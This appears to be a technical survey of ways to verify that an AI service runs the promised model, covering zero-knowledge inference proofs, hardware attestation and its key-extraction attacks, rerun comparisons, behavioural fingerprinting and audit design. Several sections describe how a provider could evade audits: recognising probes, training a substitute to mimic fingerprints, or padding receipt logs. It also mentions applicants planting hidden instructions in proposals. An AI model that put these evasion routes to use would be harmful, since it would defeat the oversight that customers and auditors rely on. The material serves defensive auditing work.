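Anchuri and colleagues first tried checking isolated neurons, which worked badly. When they compared different models, the values usually differed only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would often pass. A path from the answer back to the question has to go through every layer, and the provider can't change the question it ends at.

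The provider only has to save its intermediate values, hash them and reveal a few, which takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the proofs are somewhat larger than those of full proof systems. Tests on an image classifier and on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights supported the idea that models that behave very differently also differ along most paths.

#### What the customer gives up

The guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call "other-model soundness", covers a provider that substitutes a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the promised one. It may not cover the substitution of a lightly compressed copy of the right model, or of one retrained to misbehave only in rare cases. FlashProve, by contrast, is designed to reject an answer from any weights other than the committed ones.

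A provider might also run the correct model and then invent values to support a different answer. Anchuri and colleagues have not proved that their protocol prevents this. They tried several natural ways of forging the values, such as working backwards from the false answer, and the protocol detected them all. This is encouraging, but proof-of-learning also looked hard to forge at first.

The protocol isn't zero-knowledge either. Each check reveals actual weights and internal values, which a developer who keeps its model secret would want to avoid. Anchuri and colleagues discuss ways to add secrecy and expect the result to remain much faster than current proof systems.

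They recommend the method when a customer sends many questions and the provider has something to lose if caught. Suppose each check catches cheating only 10% of the time. If the provider cheated on 50 answers and the customer checked them all, the customer would have a 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, chance of catching it at least once. But the customer might have relied on some of the false answers before catching the provider. A company that suspects its supplier of using a cheaper model could accept that, but someone who needs to know whether one particular answer is genuine probably couldn't.

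### Errors in the proof system

A customer who relies on a full proof has to trust the mathematics behind it and the program that checks it, either of which can contain mistakes.

#### Challenges from a hash function

In the sumcheck example, the verifier chose 4 and 6 only after seeing the prover's lines. If the prover had known the numbers in advance, it could have invented lines that fitted them. But a customer who downloads a finished proof can't choose any numbers. The usual solution is the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which the prover hashes everything it has committed to and sent so far, and uses the result as the next random number. The verifier can repeat the hash, and the prover can't predict it before deciding what to send.

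A programmer can easily get this wrong by forgetting to include the commitment in the hash. A dishonest prover can then claim that the total is 18, make up both lines, and compute the numbers the hash function will produce before choosing four numbers whose formula gives the right value at the end.

Even when these systems are implemented correctly, their security proofs usually assume that the hash function is a perfect source of random numbers, which no real hash function is. Cryptographers had long known of artificial protocols in which this assumption caused security problems. In 2025 they found a way to forge Fiat–Shamir proofs in a standard type of proof system, using a computation designed for the purpose. The computation includes the hash function, so it can work out the challenges in advance.

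The finding doesn't mean that anyone can forge a proof of an ordinary language model's answers, because such a model doesn't calculate the hash function used to check it. But it is now harder to assume that a secure interactive protocol will stay secure when a hash function replaces the verifier. FlashProve also uses hash functions to turn an interactive proof into one that a customer can download. Anthropic expects its design to withstand quantum computers, but that is a separate question.

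#### Proofs about the program

Anthropic used Claude to help build FlashProve. Constantin reports that because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The Lean proofs cover completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

FlashProve comes with two verifiers. One is written in Lean and is slow, but the team has proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The other is written in C++ and takes 17 seconds. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the fast verifier works, although a forger would look for a case that the tests missed. In an important dispute, a customer could run the slow verifier as well.

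Anthropic acknowledges a larger gap. The team doesn't guarantee that the protocol's paper, Lean model and working code all describe the same thing, so a theorem about the Lean model may not hold for the code. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code, and Anthropic has published a visual guide to make this easier.

Nobody has formally checked the prover, but a customer has less reason to worry about this because a sound verifier will reject a false proof however the prover made it. The risk is greater for the provider, because a faulty prover could leak information about the model's weights.

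Lean's approval of a proof also needs some interpretation. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean, recommends running several tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. The post also mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that could let it accept a false proof.

Such proofs can be connected to the code that people actually run. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the encryption software of the messaging app Signal. The proofs cover the unmodified software, down to the instructions that the processor carries out. Readers still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define what the software should do and how the processor behaves. A similar effort for the C++ verifier in Anthropic's FlashProve would remove much of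 the doubt about whether the verifier's code matches the theorem.

### What a valid proof establishes

If the cryptography is secure and the verifier works correctly, a valid proof establishes the following:

```
The prover has a set of weights that matches this commitment,
and the agreed computation, run with those weights on this input,
gives this output.
```

A proof doesn't attach a name to the weights, so a provider could commit to a small model, advertise it under a large model's name, and produce a valid proof for every answer. The customer needs someone trustworthy, such as an auditor who has examined the large model, to confirm which commitment belongs to it.

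The input is the text the model received, which may include instructions that the provider added to the customer's question. The proof doesn't cover filters that change the answer afterwards, unless the agreed computation includes them.

Many models choose each token at random from several likely ones. For these models, the statement being proved has to specify where the random numbers come from. Otherwise a provider could generate a hundred answers, pick the one it prefers and truthfully prove that the model produced it.

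A valid proof doesn't show that the answer is true or how the developer trained the weights. If a model recited a solution it had memorized from SWE-bench Verified, the developer could still correctly prove that the committed weights produced it.

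## Cheaper checks on a served model

A full proof from a system like FlashProve takes dozens of times as much computation as generating the answer. Customers who can't pay for that can still get weaker evidence. The provider can run the model on hardware that signs a record of what it loaded, a trusted party can rerun a sample of the answers, or the customer can test how the service behaves.

### Signed records from hardware

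Suppose that a public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals. It keeps the model and the scoring rubric secret, because applicants who could study them would write proposals to please the model. But a rejected applicant may reasonably ask whether the agency really used the model and rubric it had approved. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes running the model in a trusted execution environment:

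1. The agency signs a manifest with the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and runtime (the software that runs the model), and posts it in a public log.
2. It hashes each proposal as submitted. It then strips out hidden text and metadata, where an applicant might have planted an instruction to give the maximum score, and hashes the cleaned version. Anything suspicious goes into a report.
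3. When the protected environment starts, the processor hashes the model, rubric, template and runtime that it has loaded. It signs the result together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. An independent verifier compares the hashes with the manifest.
4. The model scores the proposal. Before the scores leave the environment, the software signs a bundle that contains them, the hashes of the proposal and the full input, the attestation and a timestamp.
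5. The agency stores the bundle in a log that it can add to but not rewrite.

An appeals board can later check that the approved configuration scored the applicant's own file and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. A hash that doesn't match the manifest, an invalid signature or an old random number would suggest a problem.

The bundle doesn't show that the scores are fair or that the rubric is good. It is also only as useful as the manifest. An agency that keeps its own manifest can approve whatever it likes, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep it. Bicakci gives no figure for the slowdown and advises agencies to measure it on their own systems.

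#### Attacks on the hardware

This arrangement fails if anyone can steal the key that signs the attestation. In 2025 researchers published several attacks in which someone with physical access to a server attaches a device to the wires between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts the data on those wires, but an attacker can still learn a lot from how the encrypted data change. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that one of these attacks, TEE.fail, extracted a key that Intel's TDX technology uses to certify attestations and also bypassed one of AMD's protections. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's counterpart to TDX, lists three attacks on memory from just two meetings of one security conference.

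With a stolen key, a provider could run a cheap model and sign a statement that it had loaded the approved one. The customer would see every check pass.

AMD has released mitigations for some of the weaknesses. The rest may not matter much to a bank that rents machines in a cloud company's guarded data centre, because few people can get near the wires. They matter more to a customer who suspects the machine's owner, since the owner can open the case at any time. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a partial remedy in which customers get evidence that a protected machine is running in a data centre they trust.

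An attacker doesn't always need physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attacker gets the processor's security component to run arbitrary code, then reads out the secret seed from which the attestation keys are derived.

### Rerunning a sample of answers

An auditor who has the weights can randomly sample a provider's answers and run the committed model on the same prompts. If a cheaper model wrote 2% of the answers, a sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Because the answers already exist, the auditor can process all of an answer's tokens in parallel, as FlashProve's prover does, and check whether the model would have chosen them. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say in *DiFR* that processing text this way is often three to five times as fast as generating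 it.

Any customer with suitable hardware can do this if the model's weights are published. If the weights are secret, the auditor has to be someone the developer trusts with them. An auditor who samples real traffic will also see other people's questions.

#### Why honest reruns differ

As in training, the order in which a chip adds numbers affects how it rounds them. A busy server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the chip divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding in one customer's answer depends on how many other people are using the service. This usually makes no visible difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights answered the same prompt 1,000 times. It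 produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the token it scored highest.

One solution is to remove the differences. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip) that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a Qwen model with 8 billion weights gave identical output in 1,000 runs with these kernels, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

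*LLM-42* (2026) describes a way to avoid slowing down every request. The server generates tokens in the usual fast way, then replays them in groups of a fixed size so that the additions always happen in the same order. It releases only the tokens that the replay confirms and redoes the others. The overhead is roughly proportional to the share of traffic that needs reproducible answers. *Vosti* (2026) avoids replaying requests by verifying the serving software in advance, and mentions that the serving software of vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek now has deterministic modes.

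With exact repetition, one wrong token is enough to show that something has changed, but the auditor needs the same software and type of chip as the provider. Karvonen and colleagues expect that auditors will still need tests with some tolerance, because real services use many combinations of chips and software.

#### Comparing tokens

A language model gives every possible next token a score. Many serving programs then add a random number to each score and choose the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce them. Suppose that the auditor gets these results for one position in an answer:

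```
token     model's score    random number    total
river          4.10             0.55         4.65
stream         4.30             0.34         4.64
canal          3.20             0.10         3.30
```

The auditor's copy chooses "river". If the provider returned "stream", the gap is only 0.01, which a rounding difference could easily explain. If the provider returned "canal", the gap is 1.35, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. Token-DiFR, the main test Karvonen and colleagues propose, averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the gaps from honest runs.

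They tried it on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly distinguished the full model from a copy with its weights rounded to four bits. The test needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, in which the provider rounded only the intermediate values that a model stores while it writes. Many tokens are necessary because even a wrongly configured model often matches the right one on more than 95% of tokens.

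The test becomes less sensitive when the auditor has to accept several types of hardware. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the differences between two NVIDIA chips hid a small increase in the randomness setting, at least when the auditor used a simple average.

Cheating is harder to hide from an auditor who knows the seed. Without it, the auditor can only check whether the tokens were plausible on average. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a provider that served a four-bit copy of the model and adjusted its randomness until the average looked right. A test based on averages then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the copy.

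The provider therefore has to use an agreed seed and disclose how it chooses tokens. Customers of open models can avoid this requirement by requesting answers with randomness turned off, but a dishonest provider could serve the right model only for those requests. A provider might also substitute another model in only a few conversations. Since Token-DiFR needs evidence from many tokens, the other conversations in the sample could hide the substitution.

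#### Comparing internal values

An auditor can learn more from each token if the provider also saves some of the values the model computes internally. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects small ones more. The auditor recomputes the values and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size.

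In honest runs on different chips and software, at most 28 of the 128 exponents differed. When Ong and colleagues secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 did, and when they used a different model, at least 125 did. They set the limit at 38 differing exponents and got no errors in their tests. Saving the values took 0.26 milliseconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights, and checking them took 81 milliseconds.

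Karvonen and colleagues compress the internal values differently. Their method needs 25–75% less data than TOPLOC and can detect a four-bit copy from only two tokens.

Both methods show that the right model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. A provider could have a small model write the answer, then run the large model over the finished text once to obtain the correct values. This would be cheaper than having the large model generate the answer token by token. Karvonen and colleagues recommend also checking the tokens, since the small model would often produce tokens that the large one would not have produced with that seed.

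Ong and colleagues also expect small changes to a prompt, or slight fine-tuning, to be much harder to detect. A fuller comparison can help detect fine-tuning. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, the customer hides three test tokens at random places in a prompt and compares the model's complete lists of scores at those places with lists computed beforehand. Rounding on machines running the correct model changed these scores by at most about 11 in total, while a single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471. But the method only works if the provider can't tell which tokens are the test, so the provider has to run the model without being able to read the prompt. Methods that allow this with strong guarantees are slow.

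A failed rerun doesn't prove that a provider cheated. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, and some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. A rerun would flag both a bug like this and a deliberate substitution, so somebody would have to investigate which had occurred.

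### Testing behaviour from outside

If the weights are secret and the provider won't cooperate, the customer can only observe what the service does. Coding agents offer a lot to observe, because they open files, run tests and react to errors on the customer's own computer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, use this behaviour as a fingerprint. Their method, LIDAR, gives an agent three small coding tasks, each in two versions:

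- The agent fixes a bug. In the second version, the instructions also require it to run the tests.
- The agent runs the tests and then fixes a bug. In the second version, the first test run fails for a temporary reason.
- The agent follows a written specification. In the second version, one of the tests contradicts it.

LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent tested its last edit and whether it investigated a failure before retrying. Models can differ noticeably even on the first task. In one set of runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied; Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing it; and MiniMax M3 ran the unit tests.

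Wang and colleagues tested 24 models in three harnesses (scaffolds). When the test included only known models, meaning those LIDAR was set up to recognize, it identified the correct one 91–99% of the time. A real customer can't assume that the served model is a known one. When the test also included unknown models, LIDAR correctly recognized only 71–76% of the known models and mistook 12–15% of the unknown ones for known ones. Those error rates are acceptable for deciding which services to investigate, but too high for accusing a provider from one test.

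#### Authorised changes

Wang and colleagues recorded each model's reference behaviour under fixed settings, but a provider may legitimately use different ones. It can turn off a model's reasoning mode, add a system prompt or serve an official low-precision version and still be serving the model it claims to sell.

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing audit methods on Qwen3.5-27B, served in nine legitimate configurations. Every method led to false accusations in at least one configuration, and three methods rejected the service in every audit when reasoning was turned off. On one measure of distance, three of the legitimate configurations were 4.6 to 13.5 units from the default, while three altered versions of the model were 1.7 to 3.1 units away. A tolerance wide enough to accept those three configurations would therefore also accept all three altered versions.

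Collecting more data makes false accusations more likely, because turning off reasoning changes how an agent behaves, and an auditor with enough data will detect the change and mistake it for a substitution. When Lu and colleagues compared services only with the default configuration, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average rate of false accusations from 23.7% to 37%.

CertClaim avoids this by making the permitted configurations part of the claim:

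1. The auditor lists the configurations the provider may use, based on public information such as the model's documentation. Lu and colleagues used six to nine for each model.
2. The auditor runs coding tasks on a genuine copy of the model in every configuration.
3. It gives the suspect service similar tasks and some separate probe questions, and measures the agent's workflow, its usage and the text it writes.
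4. It compares all this evidence with each configuration in turn, and rejects the provider's claim only if none of them fits.

A single configuration has to explain all of the observed behavior. If an agent's workflow fits only the configuration without reasoning, but its answers to the probes fit only the one with reasoning, an honest provider could not have produced both.

Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim in 18 settings with 44 models. In every setting, its rate of false accusations was consistent with the 5% limit they had set. It detected 97% of substitutes at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random substitute as more suspicious than a random honest service, averaged 0.992. Every older method averaged less than 0.77, and guessing would give 0.5. CertClaim's main failures were on merged models, which mix the weights of the promised model with those of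 a close relative, and there its AUC was 0.877.

The 5% limit holds only if the provider uses a listed configuration throughout the audit. Even then, a customer who audited 20 honest providers might accuse one of them. For models with secret weights, the "genuine copy" is the developer's own service, so CertClaim can expose a dishonest reseller. It would miss a cheaper model that the developer had already substituted, because the auditor would be comparing that model with itself.

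#### Known probes

A provider that recognizes audit requests can send them to the real model and serve everyone else a cheaper one. Lu and colleagues simulated a provider that did this for half of the probe questions. CertClaim still detected the substitutes whose coding behaviour clearly differed, but its detection rate for a four-bit copy fell to 15%.

The coding tasks can also reveal an audit. A simple text classifier trained on ten leaked audits recognized at least 99.6% of new audits that used invented tasks. It recognized at most 1.1% when the auditor instead drew tasks from real bug reports in the same projects as ordinary traffic.

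A provider can also train a substitute to pass the test. Anyone can buy the real model's answers to a published set of probes, and a provider could fine-tune a cheaper model on them until it responds like the real one. The cheaper model then has to match the real one only on the probes, which is much easier than matching it on customers' work. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research, GhostPrint, in which a weaker model was tuned to imitate a fingerprint. They tested LIDAR against providers that hide a model's name or reword its final replies, but not against this kind of imitation.

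#### A secret signal in reasoning summaries

An auditor can make imitation harder by using a signal that the provider doesn't know. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the signal in the reasoning summary, a short account of the model's reasoning that may appear alongside an answer. The method, SUMMARK, requires the provider's participation. Before the service opens, the auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary for each model, and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. Later the auditor counts the chosen words in a summary and checks whether there are as many as the promised model should produce.

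Zhang and colleagues tested this on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they detected on average 99.9% of substitutions for mathematics questions, 97.5% for general questions and 100% for code. The add-on had little effect on answer quality.

The signal is easier to damage than these results suggest. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the summaries bilingually, detection on mathematics fell to 79% on average and 57.4% in the worst case. They also trained substitute models on genuine summaries, and for one pair of models 62.9% of the forged summaries passed. Even an undamaged signal only shows which model wrote the summary, so a provider could have a cheap model write the answer and the promised model summarize it.

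### Choosing a check

| Check | Who must cooperate | What stays secret | What it detects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Provider and chip manufacturer | Weights, rubric and prompts | Changes to the listed files and software, unless someone has stolen a key | Bicakci gives no figure |
| Exact reruns | Provider, and an auditor with the weights | Weights, from everyone but the auditor | Any change that alters a token | About 34–62% in serving speed in early versions, plus the reruns |
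| Token-DiFR | As for exact reruns, with an agreed seed | As for exact reruns | Rounded weights or wrong settings, given 300–5,000 tokens | Nothing extra for the provider; one pass per answer for the auditor |
| TOPLOC | Provider, and an auditor with the weights | As for exact reruns | A different model or prompt, but not which model wrote the text | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus one pass per answer |
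| LIDAR | Nobody, if the auditor can use the genuine models | Weights | Which familiar model the service most resembles | 90 reference runs per model and harness, then 6 per test |
| CertClaim | Nobody, if the auditor can use a genuine copy | Weights | Most substitutes, but not some merged models or well-disguised copies | 24–96 reference runs per configuration, then 6 per audit, plus probes |
| SUMMARK | Provider, and an auditor with early access to the models | The auditor's key and word lists | A different model behind the summary, but not behind the answer | One small add-on to train per model |

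## Combining the proofs in one audit

A developer could train a small model on public-domain books, prove every training step and publish the proof, then sell access to a different model trained on whatever data it could find. The proof would be valid, but it would cover a model that nobody uses. Another developer could commit to a set of weights and prove that every answer its customers receive was generated with them. Customers would know that they always get the same model, but that model may have memorized the answers to every public test.

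*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can help each other, distinguishes computational integrity from data integrity. Computational integrity means that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input. Data integrity means that the input came from the stated source. A proof that certain weights produced an answer provides computational integrity but does not show where the weights came from.

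A developer can close that gap by making both proofs refer to the same commitment. If the commitment at the end of the training proof is also the one used to verify the answers, customers are using the model trained on the declared data.

### Audit functions

With the second half of ZKAudit, outsiders can ask questions about the data and weights that its training proofs cover. Each question takes the form of an audit function:

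1. After the developer has published its commitments and training proof, an outsider, such as a copyright holder, proposes a function.
2. If the developer agrees, it runs the function privately on its data and weights.
3. It publishes the result, with a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the function correctly.
4. Inside this proof it hashes the weights again, and the outsider checks that the hash matches the commitment from the end of training.

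Without step 4, the developer could prove the training of one model and run the audit on another.

In the copyright audit, the developer extracts numerical features from every training image and proves that no image's features are too similar to those of the copyright holder's image. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this on 1,020 photographs of flowers for $108, or about ten cents each. An audit of the data's demographic make-up would cost the same. At that rate, searching ten million items would cost about a million dollars, in addition to the cost of proving the training.

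The censorship audit examines what the finished model does. A user suspects that a recommender system is burying a particular item. The developer draws other items at random, proves how the model scores them, and reports what share of them the suspect item outranks. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of samples *n* needed to get within a margin ε of the true share, with a probability of at most δ of missing it:

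```
n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)
```

With δ at 10%, an audit with a margin of five percentage points needs 600 samples and costs $0.42, while a margin of one point needs 14,979 samples and costs $10.59. The bound is conservative, and the actual errors were only 1.1 and 0.1 points, respectively.

A developer will sometimes have good reason to refuse a function. A function that returned the training data would be a legitimate calculation, but no company with secrets would agree to it. Questions that are harmless individually can also reveal a lot together. A rival allowed to ask whether the data contain a particular document could ask about a million documents and reconstruct much of the list of training documents.

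The outsider shouldn't reveal the function before the developer has committed to its data. A developer that knew the similarity threshold in advance could reword copied items until they fell just below it.

A full audit also involves many proofs, and a forger only has to break one. For a run with *D* data items and *T* training steps, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues count at most *D* + 4*T* hashes, commitments and proofs. They estimate that with millions of steps, this reduces security by about 25 bits. Their components start with 128 bits, so a forger would need about 2¹⁰³ attempts instead of 2¹²⁸, which is still infeasible. A forger would do better to look for gaps between proofs, where one proof doesn't establish something that another relies on.

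### One claim from start to finish

Take a developer that makes a two-part claim: its model never trained on a certain public test, and the model that took the test is the one customers use. The test has 500 short questions. Let R be the Merkle root of the training data and C the commitment to the finished weights. The audit could go like this:

| When | Who | What they publish |
|---|---|---|
| March | Test's owner | The 500 questions and answers, with a hash of the file |
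| May | Developer | R, with a timestamp from somebody else |
| September, after training | Developer | C, and a proof that training on the data under R produced the weights under C |
| September | Developer | A proof that an agreed audit function found none of the 500 questions in the data under R |
| October | Developer | Its answers to the test, and a proof that the weights under C produced them |
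| Daily from November | Developer | A Merkle root of all the answers it has given customers that day |
| Daily from November | Auditor | A random selection of those answers, which the developer then has to prove |

The proofs fit together through R and C:

```
training proof     data under R       gave   weights under C
exclusion proof    data under R       hold   none of the 500 questions
test proof         weights under C    gave   the 500 test answers
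service proofs     weights under C    gave   the selected customers' answers
```

A verifier has to compare these values as well as check each proof.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) developed the kind of proof that the test requires. They run a model on a set of questions and combine the proofs into an attestation that fixed, secret weights achieved a stated score. With FlashProve, one H100 chip would take about 78 minutes to prove 500 answers of up to 1,024 tokens each, including the question.

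The test's owner can compare hashes to check that the developer used the right questions, and then mark the answers. A rival company can verify all the published proofs without seeing the data or the weights. If the auditor selects a customer's answer, the customer can check that the answer's proof uses the same C as the test. The auditor needs customers who will share the selected conversations, or run the verifier themselves and report the result, but it doesn't need access to the developer's machines.

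Anyone who relies on the exclusion proof should read the audit function first, since it may not recognise a paraphrased question.

Nobody can complete this chain today for a large language model. FlashProve can supply the test and service proofs for a model with 400 billion weights, but ZKAudit's training proofs only work for models with up to about 3.5 million weights.

### A test written after the commitment

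If the developer still publishes C in September but the owner doesn't write the test until October, the developer fixes its weights before the questions exist, so it can't have trained those weights on them. For this part of the claim, the developer no longer needs the training proof, the exclusion proof or even R.

The remaining work costs about $6. Committing to a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick takes 39 minutes, so the commitment and the 500 test proofs together take about two hours on a chip that costs $3 an hour.

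The argument requires that C existed before the test questions did. A timestamp shows that C existed by September, but it can't show that the questions didn't, and the developer might have seen an early draft. The owner can deal with this by building the test from something nobody could have known in September, such as bug reports filed in October.

A newly written question can also have an answer that is already in the training data. If the owner writes a question in October about a bug that somebody fixed in June, the training data may well include the fix. The model may then reproduce the answer from memory, even though the developer didn't train it on the question.

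Once its servers receive the test, the developer could also train its next model on the questions, so any weights it commits to later need a different test. And it could commit to twenty models in September, test them all and report only the best score. A proof about the best-scoring model wouldn't reveal that the others were tested.

Timing doesn't help verify claims about older material, so a developer that says it never trained on pirated books still has to prove what it trained on.

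### How many answers to check

Even after a properly proved test, the developer could serve some customers a cheaper model. If a share *p* of all answers comes from a substitute, and the auditor selects *n* answers at random for the developer to prove, then:

```
P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

1 − 0.99^300 = 95.1%
```

300 checks have about a 95% chance of exposing a provider that uses a substitute model for 1% of its answers. At 110 tokens per second and 1,024 tokens per request, generating the proofs takes about 47 minutes on one H100 and costs about $2.30. The proofs take up 5.6 gigabytes, and verifying them one after another, at 17 seconds each, takes 85 minutes.

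Rarer substitution takes more work to find:

| Share of answers from a substitute | Checks for a 95% chance | Proving time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4.5 minutes |
| 1% | 300 | 47 minutes |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 7.8 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3.2 days |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many answers the provider gives, so 300 is enough for a service with a thousand customers or a hundred million. But each group that wants its own guarantee needs its own 300 checks. If the provider cheats on 1% of the answers it gives to one small country, a worldwide sample of 300 will almost certainly miss it.

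A large provider might prefer to prove a fixed share of its traffic. Since a FlashProve proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as serving the request, proving 1 answer in 1,000 adds roughly 7% to the computing needed for serving. At the heaviest load Anthropic tested, the ratio is 94 and proving adds about 9%. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a service that gives a million short answers a day would prove 1,000 of them and reach 300 checks about every seven hours.

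The 7% is probably too high for a service that writes long answers. According to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of the FlashProve technical report, the comparison counts only prefill, the stage in which a model reads the text it receives, and leaves out the slower stage in which it writes its answer one token at a time. More efficient serving software would push the percentage back up.

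孙 also reports that each proof in the main test checked only the first output token. That would be a poor audit, because a provider could have the real model write the first token and a cheaper one write the rest. Proofs that covered every token of the reply took no measurably longer to produce, so an auditor should insist on them. The main test also checked that the token was the one the model scored highest, which wouldn't work for a service that picks tokens at random.

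The limit of 1,024 tokens per request is harder to get around. The developer can't prove an answer in a longer conversation, so it could use the real model for short conversations and a substitute for long ones, and pass every check.

A developer willing to reveal some weights could instead use the sampling method of Anchuri and colleagues, which checks random paths through the network. If each check detects a substitute model only 10% of the time, an auditor needs about 3,000 checks instead of 300 to find substitution in 1% of answers. This is still worthwhile because each check takes the provider only milliseconds.

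### Fixing the answers before the draw

All these percentages assume that the developer can't predict or influence which answers the auditor will select. As in an audit of a training run, the auditor therefore has to draw the sample after the developer can no longer change the record:

1. With each answer, the developer sends the customer a signed receipt containing a salted hash of the prompt and answer.
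2. At the end of the day it builds a Merkle tree from all the receipts and publishes the root.
3. Afterwards, a public source of randomness releases a number, which determines the 300 answers to check.
4. The developer has to prove every one of them by a deadline. A missing proof counts as a failure, because otherwise the developer could blame a broken disk whenever the draw picked a substitute.

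The selection should come from an outside source rather than from the Merkle root, although ZKAudit can use the root to choose the order of the training data. If the root determined the selection, a cheating developer could add a meaningless entry to the tree, see which answers the new root selects, and repeat this until the selection included no answers from substitute models. If substitutes produced 1% of the answers, a random draw of 300 would miss them all about one time in twenty, so the developer would need about twenty attempts.

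The developer can also leave the substituted answers out of the tree. Customers can catch this by asking for proof that their receipts are in it. If the developer omits 10,000 answers and one customer in a thousand checks, about ten will find their receipts missing.

A developer could more subtly pad the tree with invented requests. Adding nine for every real one would reduce the share of substitutes from 1% to 0.1%, and 300 checks would then catch the developer only about 26% of the time. An auditor could look for padding by comparing the size of the tree with the number of billed requests.

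### Gaps between the proofs

Every proof in the chain can be valid while the chain as a whole proves nothing, because R or C changed between one proof and the next. Most of these changes come from ordinary engineering, and a developer may make one without meaning to deceive anyone.

#### Preparing the data

R covers the data only in their final form, so a complete audit also needs evidence of how the developer prepared them. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest using vSQL, which proves the results of database queries, to show that the developer retrieved the data correctly. A general-purpose proof system such as RISC Zero could then show that the developer ran the declared program to convert the data into the model's input format.

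These additions still wouldn't show that the original source was honest. For example, Allen and colleagues note that a system can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining.

#### Later fine-tuning

In December the developer fine-tunes its model to make it more polite. The new weights have a new commitment, C2, so the proofs about C apply only to the retired model.

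To close this gap, the developer has to prove that it started from the weights under C, trained them on a second committed dataset and ended with the weights under C2. It also has to run the audit function on the second dataset, since even a small fine-tuning set can contain 500 test questions.

The Verifiable Fine-Tuning system of Akgül and colleagues produces nearly the proof this audit needs. But it starts from a public model, so a developer with secret weights would need a version that starts from a commitment to those weights. At the reported speeds, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take two to four days. A developer that used reinforcement learning would need a different proof.

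If customers only care about the score, the developer can skip all this by taking another new test with the weights under C2.

#### Compression to four bits

Rounding the weights to four bits leaves only 16 possible values for each and changes the file's hash, so the compressed model no longer matches C. The developer can commit to the compressed weights separately and prove that they are a rounded version of the originals. If *w* is an original weight, *q* the whole number that replaces it and *s* the size of one rounding step, the proof has to show for every weight that:

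```
|w − s × q|  ≤  s / 2
```

With a step of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.37 becomes 4, which stands for 0.4. The error is 0.03, within the limit of 0.05. Proving that the rounding stays within this limit is much simpler than proving a training step, and the developer only has to do it once for each compressed version. Some compression methods don't always round to the nearest value and would need a looser limit. If a method uses sample text to decide how to round each weight, the developer also has to declare that text as a dataset.

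The developer should also take the test with the compressed version, if that is what it sells.

The FlashProve experiment has this gap. 孙 explains that the team took a third party's published four-bit version of Maverick and converted it into a model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. The commitment is therefore two conversions away from the weights that Meta trained. Anyone can check the conversions by repeating them, because the weights are public. If the weights were secret, customers would need a proof that the conversions were done correctly.

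The conversion to whole numbers can also prevent an honest provider from proving a genuine answer. Ordinary serving software uses floating-point numbers, and when two tokens are almost tied, it may choose a different token than the whole-number model would. The provider can avoid this by serving the same whole-number model that it uses for the proof.

#### Incompatible commitments

Two proof systems may commit to the same weights and produce values with nothing visibly in common. ZKAudit can use Poseidon, a hash function that takes relatively little computation inside a zero-knowledge proof. FlashProve encodes the weights before committing to them with its own hash functions. A customer who holds one value from each system can't tell whether the two values belong to the same model.

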